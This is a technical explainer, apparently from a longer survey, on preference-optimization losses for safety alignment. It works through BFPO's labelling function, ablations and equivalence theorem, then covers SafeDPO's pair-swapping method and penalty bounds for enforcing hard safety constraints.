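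The paper is inconsistent about the sign of α. The version published at ICLR 2025 describes a negative α as useful, but the formula subtracts α, and the reported values of 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1 require α = +0.5. The preprint's training details also give α = −0.5 for the run that the ablation table lists as α = 0.5. The inconsistency probably comes from an earlier convention that added α. A developer who put −0.5 into the printed formula would get 2, 1.5, 0.5 and 0. The model would then learn to prefer the more helpful of two unsafe responses and would learn no preference for a safe response over a more helpful unsafe one.

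**$B_3$** looks like a simple scale factor, but the equivalence theorem for BFPO requires $B_3(B_1 - 1) = 1$, so changing $B_3$ also changes $B_1$. If $B_2B_3$ stays at −0.5, the four values become

$$B_3 + 0.5, \qquad 0.5, \qquad -0.5, \qquad -(B_3 + 0.5).$$

Raising $B_3$ therefore widens the gap between safe and unsafe responses without changing the other two targets. In this respect, $B_3$ is similar to the multiplier λ in the combined reward.

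Dividing all four values by **β** changes the size of the targets but not their proportions. In the main experiments, β is 0.01, so the values at α = 0.5 become log-ratio gaps of 100, 50, −50 and −100. A gap of 100 multiplies the odds of one response over the other by about $10^{43}$.

### Four responses, worked exactly

Zhang and colleagues tested the loss on a toy problem with four responses and no prompt. Responses $y_1$ and $y_3$ are safe, while $y_2$ and $y_4$ are unsafe. The helpfulness order is $y_1 \succ y_2 \succ y_3 \succ y_4$, so the intended ranking is $y_1 \succ y_3 \succ y_4 \succ y_2$. They trained a policy with one adjustable number per response for 1,800 steps on all the pairs, with β = 1 and α = 0.5, and repeated the run five times. BFPO recovered the intended ranking, while DPO and IPO, trained on the helpfulness labels alone, recovered the helpfulness order.

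The answer can also be calculated directly. The six targets are:

| Pair | Safety labels | Target | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ over $y_2$ | Safe, unsafe | 1 | 1.25 |
| $y_1$ over $y_3$ | Safe, safe | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| $y_1$ over $y_4$ | Safe, unsafe | 1 | 1 |
| $y_2$ over $y_3$ | Unsafe, safe | −1 | −1 |
| $y_2$ over $y_4$ | Unsafe, unsafe | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| $y_3$ over $y_4$ | Safe, unsafe | 1 | 0.75 |

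As in the previous section, the least-squares score of each response is its average target:

$$\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \tfrac14(1 + 0.5 + 1) = 0.625, & u_2 &= \tfrac14(-1 - 1 - 0.5) = -0.625,\\
u_3 &= \tfrac14(-0.5 + 1 + 1) = 0.375, & u_4 &= \tfrac14(-1 + 0.5 - 1) = -0.375.
\end{aligned}$$

With a uniform reference policy, these scores give probabilities of 41.1% for $y_1$, 11.8% for $y_2$, 32.0% for $y_3$ and 15.1% for $y_4$. This is the intended order, but the two unsafe responses still have a combined probability of 26.9%, down from 50% in the reference policy. IPO on the helpfulness labels would leave them with 43.8%. A smaller β sharpens the distribution, and at β = 0.1 the unsafe responses together have less than 0.01%.

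The last column of the table shows that four of the six fitted gaps miss their targets. The targets contradict one another, as adding them up around the triangle of $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ shows:

$$t(y_1,y_2) + t(y_2,y_3) + t(y_3,y_1) = 1 - 1 - 0.5 = -0.5.$$

Both safe responses, $y_1$ and $y_3$, are supposed to beat $y_2$ by exactly 1, which would make them equally good, but $y_1$ is also supposed to beat $y_3$ by 0.5. These targets conflict because BFPO defines helpfulness relative to the other response in the pair, so $y_3$ counts as unhelpful when paired with $y_1$ but helpful when paired with $y_4$.

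No value of α removes the problem. The targets add up to −α around two of the four triangles and to 1 − α around the other two, so at least two of the four sums are always nonzero. At α = 0.5 the unavoidable error is small, one eighteenth of the sum of the squared targets.

### How the shift changes the ranking

For a general α, the four scores are

$$u_1 = 1 - \tfrac34\alpha, \qquad u_2 = -\tfrac12 - \tfrac14\alpha, \qquad u_3 = \tfrac14 + \tfrac14\alpha, \qquad u_4 = -\tfrac34 + \tfrac34\alpha.$$

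The coefficients of α follow the helpfulness order, so as α increases, the most helpful response loses the most and the least helpful gains the most, regardless of safety. All six targets have the right sign for any α between 0 and 1, but the policy learns the intended ranking only when α is between 0.25 and 0.75. Below 0.25, it favours the more helpful unsafe response, $y_2$, over $y_4$, and above 0.75, it favours the less helpful safe response, $y_3$, over $y_1$.

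In this example, raising α also makes the policy less safe. The total probability of the two unsafe responses rises from 21.2% at α = 0 to 26.9% at α = 0.5 and 32.1% at α = 0.9, because the least helpful response, $y_4$, is unsafe and gains most as α rises. If the least helpful response were a refusal, that gain would go to a safe response. So raising α should improve safety only where unhelpful responses are mostly safe.

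The effect of $B_3$ is more predictable. Raising it from 0.5 to 2 at α = 0.5 cuts the total for the unsafe responses from 26.9% to 7.6% and leaves the gap between the two safe responses at 0.25.

### The training algorithm

BFPO uses two datasets. The safety dataset has helpfulness comparisons and a safety label for each response, while the helpfulness dataset has only comparisons. Training starts from a supervised fine-tuned model, which also serves as the reference policy. Each step then works as follows:

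1. The code draws one batch from the safety dataset and another of the same size from the helpfulness dataset.
2. It computes the log-ratio gap for each pair.
3. It computes the targets from the labels, treating every response in the helpfulness dataset as safe.
4. It adds the gradients from the two batches and updates the policy once.

In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues applied this method to Mistral-7B, with 30,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 30,000 from UltraFeedback, a set of ranked responses to general instructions. They updated only the second feed-forward layer in each transformer block. This stage took about six hours on four A100 GPUs, after a fine-tuning stage of similar length.

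Treating all the helpfulness data as safe gives every pair in it the same target, $(1-\alpha)/\beta$. At α = 0.5, BFPO is therefore identical to IPO on half of its training data. Zhang and colleagues justify the assumption on the grounds that most helpfulness data passes through human filtering. If the more helpful response in a pair is unsafe and the other is safe, the pair gets a value of +0.5 instead of the correct −1, which trains the model to prefer the unsafe response. A developer could reduce this risk by running a safety classifier over the helpfulness data.

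The algorithm allows safety labels to be generated automatically. To improve a finished chat model, Zhang and colleagues had it answer each of 9,000 harmful prompts twice. A classifier marked which responses were harmful, and a ranking model called PairRM ranked them by helpfulness. This produced 1,500 prompts with labelled pairs without human annotation, and training on them took about ten minutes.

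### What the ablations found

Zhang and colleagues measured helpfulness by the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions. They measured safety with two scores. The generative score is the percentage of responses to harmful or provocative prompts that a classifier labeled harmless. The discriminative score averages results on tests of bias, ethics and toxicity, most of which measure whether the model recognizes a problem. The figures below come from the Mistral setup.

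| α | Target value, two safe responses | Target value, two unsafe responses | Helpfulness | Generative safety | Discriminative safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 12.76 | 92.87 | 59.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 13.61 | 87.39 | 59.81 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 14.06 | 91.73 | 60.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 13.33 | 95.24 | 59.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 9.01 | 96.28 | 57.34 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 7.21 | 96.66 | 56.44 |

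As α increases from 0.1 to 0.9, generative safety rises steadily, while helpfulness falls by almost half, mostly above α = 0.5. The fall in helpfulness fits the formula, because every pair in the helpfulness dataset has the value 1 − α, so its target is nine times smaller at α = 0.9 than at α = 0.1. The rise in safety is the opposite of what happened with the four responses. A likely reason is that the less helpful responses to harmful prompts are often refusals.

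The trend would put the generative score at α = 0 slightly below the score at α = 0.1, but it is 5.5 points higher. Most of the difference comes from AdvBench, a set of harmful prompts on which the share of harmless responses was 96.15% at α = 0 and 82.31% at α = 0.1. The tables give no error bars, so a gap of a few points between two settings may be due to chance.

For $B_3$, the results were:

| $B_3$ | Target values for the four kinds of pair | Helpfulness | Generative safety | Average safety |
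|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75, 0.5, −0.5, −0.75 | 13.15 | 94.25 | 76.94 |
| 0.5 | 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1 | 13.33 | 95.24 | 77.16 |
| 1 | 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 | 11.36 | 95.12 | 77.70 |
| 2 | 2.5, 0.5, −0.5, −2.5 | 9.00 | 95.47 | 77.07 |

The paper prints the last value in the bottom row as −0.25, but the formula gives −2.5. According to the text, a smaller $B_3$ improves safety, but the smallest value in the table has the lowest generative and average safety scores.

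Increasing $B_3$ from 0.5 to 2 lowered helpfulness by about a third and raised generative safety by only 0.23 points. The four-response calculation predicts no drop in helpfulness, because $B_3$ doesn't affect the gap between safe responses, but it assumes the policy can fit every response separately. In a language model, all pairs share the same weights, and the gradient of a squared loss is proportional to the distance from the target. At the start of training, a mixed pair therefore gets twice the weight of a pair of safe responses in the gradient when $B_3 = 0.5$, and five times the weight when $B_3 = 2$. This probably explains some of the lost helpfulness.

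The results are much more sensitive to β. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 cut helpfulness from 13.33 to 6.40 and generative safety from 95.24 to 81.45. At β = 1, the scores were 6.74 and 77.52. Both scores fall because a larger β shrinks all the targets. Zhang and colleagues note that other settings, such as the learning rate, need retuning when β changes, and the ablation doesn't separate these effects.

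They tested balanced batches only at α = 0. Replacing them with random draws from the combined data raised helpfulness from 12.76 to 15.59 and lowered generative safety from 92.87 to 88.76. They conclude that balancing eases the conflict between the two goals. However, both datasets had 30,000 pairs in the main setup, so random draws would also give equal shares on average. If the ablation used the same data, balancing removed only the variation from batch to batch. The four-point drop in safety is also no larger than the unexplained difference between α = 0 and α = 0.1.

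The choice of which weights to train made a clearer difference. Using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, lowered helpfulness from 13.33 to 7.77 and raised average safety from 77.16 to 79.54. (The table for this comparison misprints 13.33 as 3.33.) Zhang and colleagues had little time to tune the LoRA runs, so better settings might recover some of the helpfulness.

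## Does the signed-target loss recover the reinforcement-learning solution?

BFPO's signed-target loss has the same solution as a reinforcement-learning problem if the compared responses come from a fixed sampling distribution. Zhang and colleagues designed BFPO's labelling function to reproduce a ranking of responses, and later proved a theorem about this connection. According to their theorem, the equivalent problem is KL-regularized reinforcement learning on a particular combined reward, but that reward is correct only under a condition that the proof uses without stating.

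### The theorem

Fix a prompt, and let $s(y)$ be 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. Let $q(y)$ be the helpfulness win rate of $y$, as in IPO, and let $\bar s$ be the average safety of the sampled responses to this prompt. The combined reward is

$$R(y) = \big(s(y) + A_1\big)\big(q(y) + A_2\big),$$

with two constants $A_1$ and $A_2$.

Zhang and colleagues give a loose argument for multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores. They say that multiplying two scores on the same scale approximates Llama 2's threshold rule, and that maximizing the product has the same effect as maximizing the smaller score. But if one response scores 1 for safety and 0.4 for helpfulness and another scores 0.6 for both, the first has the larger product (0.4 against 0.36) and the second has the larger minimum. So the theorem links BFPO to reinforcement learning on a new reward, different from those used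 in Llama 2 and Safe RLHF.

According to the theorem, two regressions have the same solution when $B_1 = 3$, $B_2 = 0$, $B_3 = \tfrac12$, $A_1 = \bar s$ and $A_2 = \tfrac12$. The first fits the log-ratio gap to $(R(y) - R(y'))/\beta$, and by Azar and colleagues' regression theorem its only minimum is the KL-regularized optimum for $R$. The second fits the gap to BFPO's labels.

### Matching the cross terms

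The proof follows the IPO argument. Expanding both squares gives the same $h^2$ term, so only the products of $h$ with the targets need to agree.

The labelling function assumes that the more helpful response comes first. To allow either order, let $I$ be 1 if $y$ beats $y'$ on helpfulness and 0 otherwise, and reverse the sign of the label when $y$ loses:

$$G(y,y') = B_3\big[s(y) - B_1 s(y') + (B_1 - 1)\,I\,\big(s(y) + s(y')\big) + B_2(2I - 1)\big].$$

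Now write $u(y) = \log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$, so that $h = u(y) - u(y')$. Since $G$ changes sign when the responses swap places, the two cross terms are

$$\mathbb{E}\big[h\,(R(y) - R(y'))\big] = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[u(y)\,(R(y) - \mathbb{E}[R])\big], \qquad \mathbb{E}[h\,G] = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[u(y)\,\bar G(y)\big],$$

where $\bar G(y)$ is the average label value of $y$ against responses from the sampling distribution. The two sides agree if $\bar G(y)$ equals $R(y)$ minus its mean.

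To compute $\bar G(y)$, replace $I$ by its average $q(y)$ and $s(y')$ by its average $\bar s$. Zhang and colleagues also replace the average of the product $I\,s(y')$ by $q(y)\,\bar s$. The result is

$$\bar G(y) = B_3(B_1 - 1)\,s\,q + B_3\,s + \big[B_3(B_1-1)\,\bar s + 2B_2B_3\big]\,q + \text{constant},$$

while the reward expands to $s\,q + A_2\,s + A_1\,q + A_1A_2$. Matching the coefficients gives three relations:

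$$B_3(B_1 - 1) = 1, \qquad A_1 = \bar s + 2B_2B_3, \qquad A_2 = B_3.$$

In the paper's appendix, the second relation has $2B_3B_3$ instead of $2B_2B_3$. This is a misprint, because the line before has the correct coefficient, and the printed version would give $A_1 = \bar s + \tfrac12$, which contradicts the theorem's constants.

The first relation fixes only the scale. If $B_3(B_1-1)$ equaled another positive number $k$, the loss would still correspond to a product of the same kind, but with a KL coefficient of $\beta/k$ and adjusted constants.

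The relations hold in the paper's four-response example. With α = 0.5, $B_2$ is −1 and half of the responses are safe, so $A_1 = 0.5 - 1 = -0.5$. The win rates are 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125, counting a comparison of a response with itself as a tie. The rewards are 0.6875, −0.5625, 0.4375 and −0.3125. Subtracting their mean of 0.0625 gives 0.625, −0.625, 0.375 and −0.375, which are the scores that the regression fits.

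Zhang and colleagues justify the shift α differently, with a proposition about adding constants to the safety and helpfulness values. As printed, the proposition shifts the safety label of the more helpful response by $p_1$ and that of the less helpful response by $p_2$, and adds $p_2$ to the helpfulness factor of the reward. This conflicts with the relation $A_2 = B_3$, since changing the shift doesn't change $B_3$. A correct version subtracts α from both safety labels. This also lowers the average safety by α, which is why α appears twice in $A_1$.

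### What the deployed constants reward

The calculations in the rest of this section go beyond Zhang and colleagues' paper but follow from its formulas. The constants used in training ($B_1 = 3$, $B_2 = -2\alpha$, $B_3 = \tfrac12$) give $A_1 = \bar s - 2\alpha$. Writing $v(y) = 1 - s(y)$ for unsafety, the reward becomes

$$R(y) = (1 + \bar s - 2\alpha)\big(q(y) + \tfrac12\big) - v(y)\big(q(y) + \tfrac12\big).$$

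The first term rewards helpfulness and the second penalizes unsafe responses. Raising α lowers the weight on helpfulness but leaves the penalty unchanged, which is consistent with the drop in helpfulness at high α in the ablation.

A safe response gets $1 + \bar s - 2\alpha$ for each unit of helpfulness, and an unsafe one gets $\bar s - 2\alpha$. BFPO's intended ranking needs the weight for safe responses to be positive and the weight for unsafe responses to be negative. Whether they are depends on the prompt, because $\bar s$ does:

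| Share of safe responses to the prompt | Weights at α = 0.1 (safe, unsafe) | Weights at α = 0.5 (safe, unsafe) | Weights at α = 0.9 (safe, unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9, −0.1 | 0.1, −0.9 | −0.7, −1.7 |
| 50% | 1.3, 0.3 | 0.5, −0.5 | −0.3, −1.3 |
| 90% | 1.7, 0.7 | 0.9, −0.1 | 0.1, −0.9 |

Both signs are correct when α lies between $\bar s/2$ and $(1+\bar s)/2$. For the four-response example, this gives the range found earlier, 0.25 to 0.75. Only α = 0.5 lies within the range for every prompt with both safe and unsafe responses, and this is a better argument for choosing 0.5 than any the paper gives.

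At α = 0.9, the model could learn to prefer the less helpful of two safe responses, even though the target for such a pair is still positive, because of mixed pairs, which compare a safe response with an unsafe one. The target margin for the safe response in a mixed pair is 0.6 if it is the more helpful of the two and 1.4 if it is the less helpful. When most of the sampled responses are unsafe, these comparisons dominate the average, and the loss favors less helpful safe responses. At α = 0.5, both margins are 1, so the targets for mixed pairs don't depend on helpfulness.

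The reward in the main text's theorem has a serious defect because it has no shift. With α = 0, both weights are positive, so a more helpful unsafe response always gets a higher reward than a less helpful unsafe one. An unsafe response can even outrank a refusal. Suppose 90% of the sampled responses to a prompt are safe, and compare an unsafe answer that wins every helpfulness comparison with a safe refusal that loses every one. The unsafe answer has a reward of 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, while the refusal has 1.9 × 0.5 = 0.95. The direct target for this pair favours the refusal by 0.5, but the refusal's many losses to other safe responses outweigh that. At α = 0.5, the refusal ranks higher, with a reward of 0.45 against −0.15 for the unsafe answer.

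Zhang and colleagues introduce α to distinguish between unsafe samples. On mostly safe prompts, it also keeps helpful unsafe answers below refusals.

### A price with no chosen limit

The reward contains no limit on harm. Since any optimal policy for a fixed weight also solves a constrained problem, the BFPO optimum is the best policy under whatever limit it happens to meet. But the developer doesn't choose that limit, and it applies to an unusual quantity.

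In the four-response example at β = 1, the trained policy gives the two unsafe responses 11.8% and 15.1% of the time. Their costs, $q + \tfrac12$, are 1.125 and 0.625, so the average cost is 0.227. BFPO has therefore solved a problem that limits the average cost to 0.227, where the cost grows with helpfulness. At β = 0.1, BFPO with the same labels solves a problem with a limit of about 0.00003.

This cost function assigns 1.5 to an unsafe answer that wins every comparison and 0.5 to one that loses every comparison. That fits BFPO's ranking of unsafe responses, but it gives a different policy from a limit on the probability of an unsafe response. Suppose the trained policy's probabilities for the two unsafe responses are swapped, so that the more helpful one gets 15.1% and the other 11.8%. The swap raises the average win rate by 0.017 without changing the total probability of an unsafe answer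 or the KL divergence from the uniform reference. The BFPO policy is therefore not the best one for a limit of 26.9% on unsafe answers.

If every unsafe response carried a flat penalty of 0.875, with the weight on helpfulness still 0.5, the optimum would be exactly the swapped policy. *BSO* uses a flat penalty $C$, which the developer sets directly, and replaces the win rate with a Bradley-Terry reward $r$. The paper proves that its loss recovers the optimal policy for the combined reward $r - Cv$ if the model is flexible enough and the data cover every response.

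BFPO's nearest equivalent is $B_3$. In the general formula the cost is $v(q + B_3)$, so at $B_3 = 2$ it runs from 2 to 3, which is higher and closer to flat. Changing α works differently. To compare the reward with the usual form $r - \lambda c$, divide it by the weight on helpfulness. This gives a multiplier and an effective KL coefficient of

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{1 + \bar s - 2\alpha}, \qquad \beta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\beta}{1 + \bar s - 2\alpha},$$

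provided that the weight is positive. When half of the responses are safe, raising α from 0 to 0.5 triples the multiplier from 0.67 to 2, but it also triples the effective KL coefficient. The policy depends on the ratio of the two, which remains 1/β, so a higher α makes harm dearer relative to helpfulness without pushing unsafe responses down any harder.

The multiplier also differs between prompts. At α = 0.5 it is $1/\bar s$, which is 10 for a prompt with 10% safe responses and 1.1 for one with 90%. An expected-cost constraint has one multiplier for all prompts. BFPO's policy can still solve a problem with that constraint exactly, but only if the objective weights the helpfulness score more heavily on prompts whose sampled responses are mostly safe. Most developers probably would not choose that weighting deliberately.

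A published response makes a related criticism. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, observe that BFPO comes with no guarantee about how far the trained policy falls short of the optimum or how far it violates a constraint. This is accurate, though a violation isn't even defined for BFPO until someone specifies a limit. Their own formulation keeps IPO's win rates and adds one. The policy maximizes its average helpfulness win rate under a KL penalty, subject to

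$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[a^c(x,y)\big] \le \kappa,$$

where $a^c(x,y)$ is the probability that annotators judge $y$ more harmful than a random response from the reference policy. The developer chooses κ, and the algorithm adjusts a multiplier to meet it.

The reference policy always scores one half on this measure, since it is as likely to lose a comparison with itself as to win. A limit of κ = 0.3 therefore only requires an improvement over the reference, as PeCAN's margin does. This method measures harm only by comparison, whereas BFPO uses absolute safety labels but sets no limit.

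### When winning depends on the opponent's safety

In one step of the proof, Zhang and colleagues replace the average of $I\,s(y')$ with the product of the averages. This treats the safety of the other response $y'$ as unrelated to whether $y$ beats it, which is implausible for harmful prompts. If unsafe responses tend to be more helpful, $y$ will beat safe responses more often than unsafe ones.

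The error is the covariance, over opponents $y'$, between losing to $y$ and being safe:

$$k(y) = \operatorname{Cov}_{y'}\big(p(y \succ y'),\, s(y')\big) = \bar s\,(1-\bar s)\,\big[w_s(y) - w_u(y)\big],$$

where $w_s(y)$ is the win rate of $y$ against safe responses and $w_u(y)$ is its win rate against unsafe ones. The covariance doesn't have to be zero. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the policy unchanged, so the theorem holds exactly whenever $k(y)$ is the same for all responses. The proof makes a second replacement of this kind when it computes the mean of $R$, and under the same condition the two errors cancel.

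In the paper's example, $k(y)$ is −0.0625 for all four responses, so the reward matched the fitted scores exactly. This match is a coincidence of the example's design. For a strict ranking of equally common responses, $k(y)$ is the same for every response only if all of them have the same safety label, or if safe and unsafe responses alternate from top to bottom in equal numbers, as they do here.

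Suppose instead that the two most helpful responses are the unsafe ones, as one would expect for a request for help with a crime. With the same helpfulness order and α = 0.5, the results are:

| Response | Safety | $k(y)$ | Fitted score | Reward minus its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ (most helpful) | Unsafe | 0.0625 | −0.625 | −0.5625 |
| $y_2$ | Unsafe | 0.1875 | −0.375 | −0.4375 |
| $y_3$ | Safe | 0.1875 | 0.625 | 0.5625 |
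| $y_4$ (least helpful) | Safe | 0.0625 | 0.375 | 0.4375 |

The fitted scores no longer match the reward, but they rank the responses in the same order. The two safe responses differ by 0.25 in fitted score and by 0.125 in reward. At β = 1, the trained policy and the optimal policy for the theorem's reward differ little, and both give unsafe answers 26.9% of the time. The policies differ more when β is smaller. At β = 0.1, the trained policy gives $y_3$ 92% of the time, while the optimal policy gives it 78% of the time.

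At other values of α, the order of the responses can also change. The fitted gap between $y_3$ and $y_4$ is $(1-\alpha)/2$, which is positive for any α below 1, but the reward gap is $(1.5 - 2\alpha)/4$, which is negative when α is above 0.75. So at α = 0.9 the trained policy favours the more helpful safe response, although its reward in the theorem is lower. The same disagreement occurs for the two unsafe responses when α is below 0.25. In both cases the intended order is the one produced by the loss.

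We can avoid the independence assumption by using $\bar G(y)$ itself as the reward. With pairs drawn independently from a fixed sampling distribution, the loss is lowest at the KL-regularized optimum for the average label value, whatever the relation between safety and helpfulness. At α = 0.5 this reward is

$$\bar G(y) = \begin{cases} 1 - \bar s + \bar s\,\big(w_s(y) - \tfrac12\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is safe,} \\[2pt] -\bar s - (1 - \bar s)\big(w_u(y) - \tfrac12\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is unsafe.} \end{cases}$$

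A safe response's score rises when it is preferred to other safe responses, while an unsafe response's score falls when it is preferred to other unsafe ones. Every safe response scores at least one half more than every unsafe response. If helpfulness preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, responses are always ranked as Zhang and colleagues intended, so the flaw in the proof does not affect the ranking at their chosen setting.

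The problem arises because BFPO multiplies a safety label by a helpfulness label. If a target instead subtracts a multiple of a harmfulness preference from a helpfulness preference, the IPO argument applies to each label separately and no covariance appears. Wei and colleagues' combined reward has this additive form. *BSO* also avoids the problem, because it uses a known flat penalty for each response and its optimal gaps are differences between scores.

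The proof also makes a smaller assumption, that the safety and helpfulness labels for a given response are uncorrelated. Zhang and colleagues treat a safety label as a random draw, and the proof multiplies a response's average safety label by its average helpfulness label. The average of the product is different if annotators who mark a borderline answer as unsafe are also more likely to rank it as unhelpful. The difference disappears when all annotators would give a response the same safety label.

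### Averages over a changing policy

In the theorem as printed, both responses come from the policy being trained. The average safety $\bar s$ and the win rates are then averages over that policy's responses, so the reward changes during training.

In the four-response example, when all responses are equally common, the average label values put $y_1$ ahead of $y_3$ by 0.25 and $y_2$ behind $y_4$ by 0.25. After training at β = 1, the policy gives safe responses 73% of the time. Averaging the same labels over this new policy puts $y_1$ ahead of $y_3$ by 0.37 and $y_2$ behind $y_4$ by 0.13. The new policy was optimal for the old averages, but it is not optimal for these.

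A solution to this version of the problem would have to be optimal for the reward it generates, so it would be an equilibrium rather than the maximum of a fixed objective. For IPO, Wei and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Calandriello and colleagues, which shows that minimizing the IPO loss on preferences between the policy's own responses amounts to finding a Nash equilibrium through self-play. At a Nash equilibrium, neither of two competing policies can gain by changing alone. Zhang and colleagues prove nothing comparable for signed targets, and IPO's uniqueness proof, as noted earlier, doesn't carry over to a changing policy.

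The simplest repair is to replace the trained policy with a fixed sampling distribution μ throughout the theorem. This also describes the algorithm better, because BFPO trains on a public dataset collected in advance. The argument then holds with $\bar G$ as the reward, under IPO's conditions of independent draws and full coverage.

The repair makes the reward depend on the dataset. Suppose a developer adds refusals to the data for a prompt until the share of safe responses rises from 20% to 80%, and the covariance condition holds before and after. At α = 0.5, the weight on helpfulness rises from 0.2 to 0.8 for safe responses and from −0.8 to −0.2 for unsafe ones. This changes the policy that best fits the whole dataset, even though the labels for the original pairs stay the same. BFPO's helpfulness data is the extreme case, because every response is treated as safe, which sets $\bar s$ to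 1 and makes the weight 2 − 2α.

The experiment on a finished chat model comes closest to the theorem's sampling assumption, because the model to be trained generated both responses to each prompt. However, Zhang and colleagues then kept only the prompts that had produced harmful responses. This removes the pairs in which both responses were safe, so the remaining pairs are not independent draws. At α = 0.5, the value in the main experiments, the mixed pairs can't make up for the missing safe pairs, so the filtered data would contain no information about which of two safe responses is more helpful.

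## Enforcing a hard constraint by swapping and discarding pairs

BFPO makes unsafe responses less likely but never rules them out, because all its targets are finite. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) aims for the hard constraint, under which every unsafe response has probability zero. It edits the preference data according to the safety labels and then runs ordinary DPO on the result. This requires helpfulness preferences and a yes-or-no safety label for each response, but no reward model, cost model, multiplier or label for which response is less harmful.

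### A reward of minus infinity

No finite price on harm produces the hard constraint, so Kim and colleagues make the price infinite. They define a new reward,

$$r_c(x,y) = \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } c(x,y) \le 0, \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and use it in the KL-regularized objective. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the usual closed-form solution becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{Z_s(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta} & \text{if } y \text{ is safe,} \\[6pt] 0 & \text{if } y \text{ is unsafe,} \end{cases}$$

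where $Z_s(x)$ is a sum over the safe responses only.

In the earlier three-response example, the helpfulness-only policy gives the unsafe answer 66.5% of the time. The new reward reduces that probability to zero, and rescaling the other two gives 73.1% for the safe answer and 26.9% for the refusal, without changing their ratio. The solution to the hard-constraint problem is therefore the helpfulness-only policy conditioned on the response being safe.

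Kim and colleagues' conference slides illustrate the intended ranking of responses with the example of a user who feels upset and might do something bad. The best response declines to support harm but offers help with coping. A bare refusal ranks second, and encouragement to act on the feeling has probability zero. Unlike BFPO, this scheme doesn't rank unsafe responses against each other.

A developer can sample from a conditioned distribution without further training by drawing responses from a model until one passes a check. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) shows that this method gives exactly the conditioned distribution. With a perfect safety check, it would take three draws on average in the example. Training is still useful because the method would take a million draws on average if the helpfulness-only policy gave a safe response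 once in a million attempts.

Training alone can only approach the constraint. Kim, Thonet and colleagues also prove that, unless P = NP, no language model that computes its next-token probabilities in polynomial time can match every such conditioned distribution. Their proof uses a model that writes a hard puzzle and then a guess at the solution, with a check that accepts only correct guesses. A model that matched the distribution of accepted texts would give positive probability only to solvable puzzles, so its probabilities could be used to tell which puzzles have solutions. This worst-case result doesn't show that safety constraints are this difficult.

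### Keep, swap or discard

To train on $r_c$ with DPO, a developer would need preferences that follow $r_c$, but annotators judged helpfulness. Kim and colleagues work out what the Bradley-Terry model would predict under $r_c$ and edit each recorded pair to match:

| More helpful response | Less helpful response | Preference under $r_c$ | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Same as for helpfulness | Keep |
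| Safe | Unsafe | Safe response always wins | Keep |
| Unsafe | Safe | Safe response always wins | Swap |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Undefined | Discard |

The code then minimizes the DPO loss on the edited pairs. An optional margin applies to pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, and it is zero in the basic version.

Suppose 80 of 100 annotators find an unsafe answer more helpful than a refusal. SafeDPO swaps those 80 pairs and keeps the other 20, so the refusal is preferred in all 100 pairs. This erases how much more helpful the unsafe answer was, which is correct if no amount of helpfulness can justify harm. It also means that the model learns about helpfulness only from pairs in which both responses are safe.

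Any finite penalty $C$ larger than the helpfulness gap reverses the preference order, which is how *BSO* justifies the swap. But swapping every pair matches an infinite penalty and only approximates a finite one. With a reward gap of 1.386 and $C = 5$, the Bradley-Terry model still predicts that the unsafe answer wins 2.6% of the time, and swapping removes those wins.

### How large a finite penalty has to be

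To justify the infinite penalty, Kim and colleagues start with a finite one. They subtract $C$ from the reward of every unsafe response and study the best policy as $C$ grows. They make two assumptions:

- **Feasibility.** For every prompt, the reference policy gives safe responses a total probability of at least δ, where δ is positive.
- **Bounded reward.** Every response that the reference policy can produce has a reward between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$.

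In the 2025 preprint of *SafeDPO*, Kim, Jang and colleagues instead assumed that, for every prompt, at least one individual safe response has probability at least δ. This is much more demanding, because any particular text is improbable. If each token in a 20-token refusal has a probability of one half, the whole refusal has a probability of about one in a million. The newer assumption applies to the combined probability of all the ways of refusing.

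With penalty $C$, the best policy gives each response a weight of $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, multiplied by $e^{-C/\beta}$ if the response is unsafe. Let $U$ be the total weight of the unsafe responses and $S$ that of the safe ones. The assumptions give

$$U \le (1-\delta)\,e^{(r_{\max}-C)/\beta}, \qquad S \ge \delta\, e^{r_{\min}/\beta}.$$

The probability of an unsafe response is $U/(S+U)$, which is at most ε when $U/S \le \varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. It is therefore enough that

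$$\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\, e^{(r_{\max}-r_{\min}-C)/\beta} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

Taking logarithms and solving for $C$ gives the bound:

$$C \ge (r_{\max}-r_{\min}) + \beta\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta} + \beta\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

(Two lines of the published proof forget to divide $C$ by β, but the final bound is correct.)

Suppose rewards span a range of 10, β is 0.1, and the reference policy gives safe responses at least 1% of the time. To keep unsafe responses below 0.1%, the penalty must be at least 10 + 0.46 + 0.69 = 11.15. Most of this comes from the reward range. If the reference policy gave safe responses only once in a million times, the required penalty would rise to just 12.07. Raising β to 1 while keeping the safe-response rate at 1% would increase it to 21.5.

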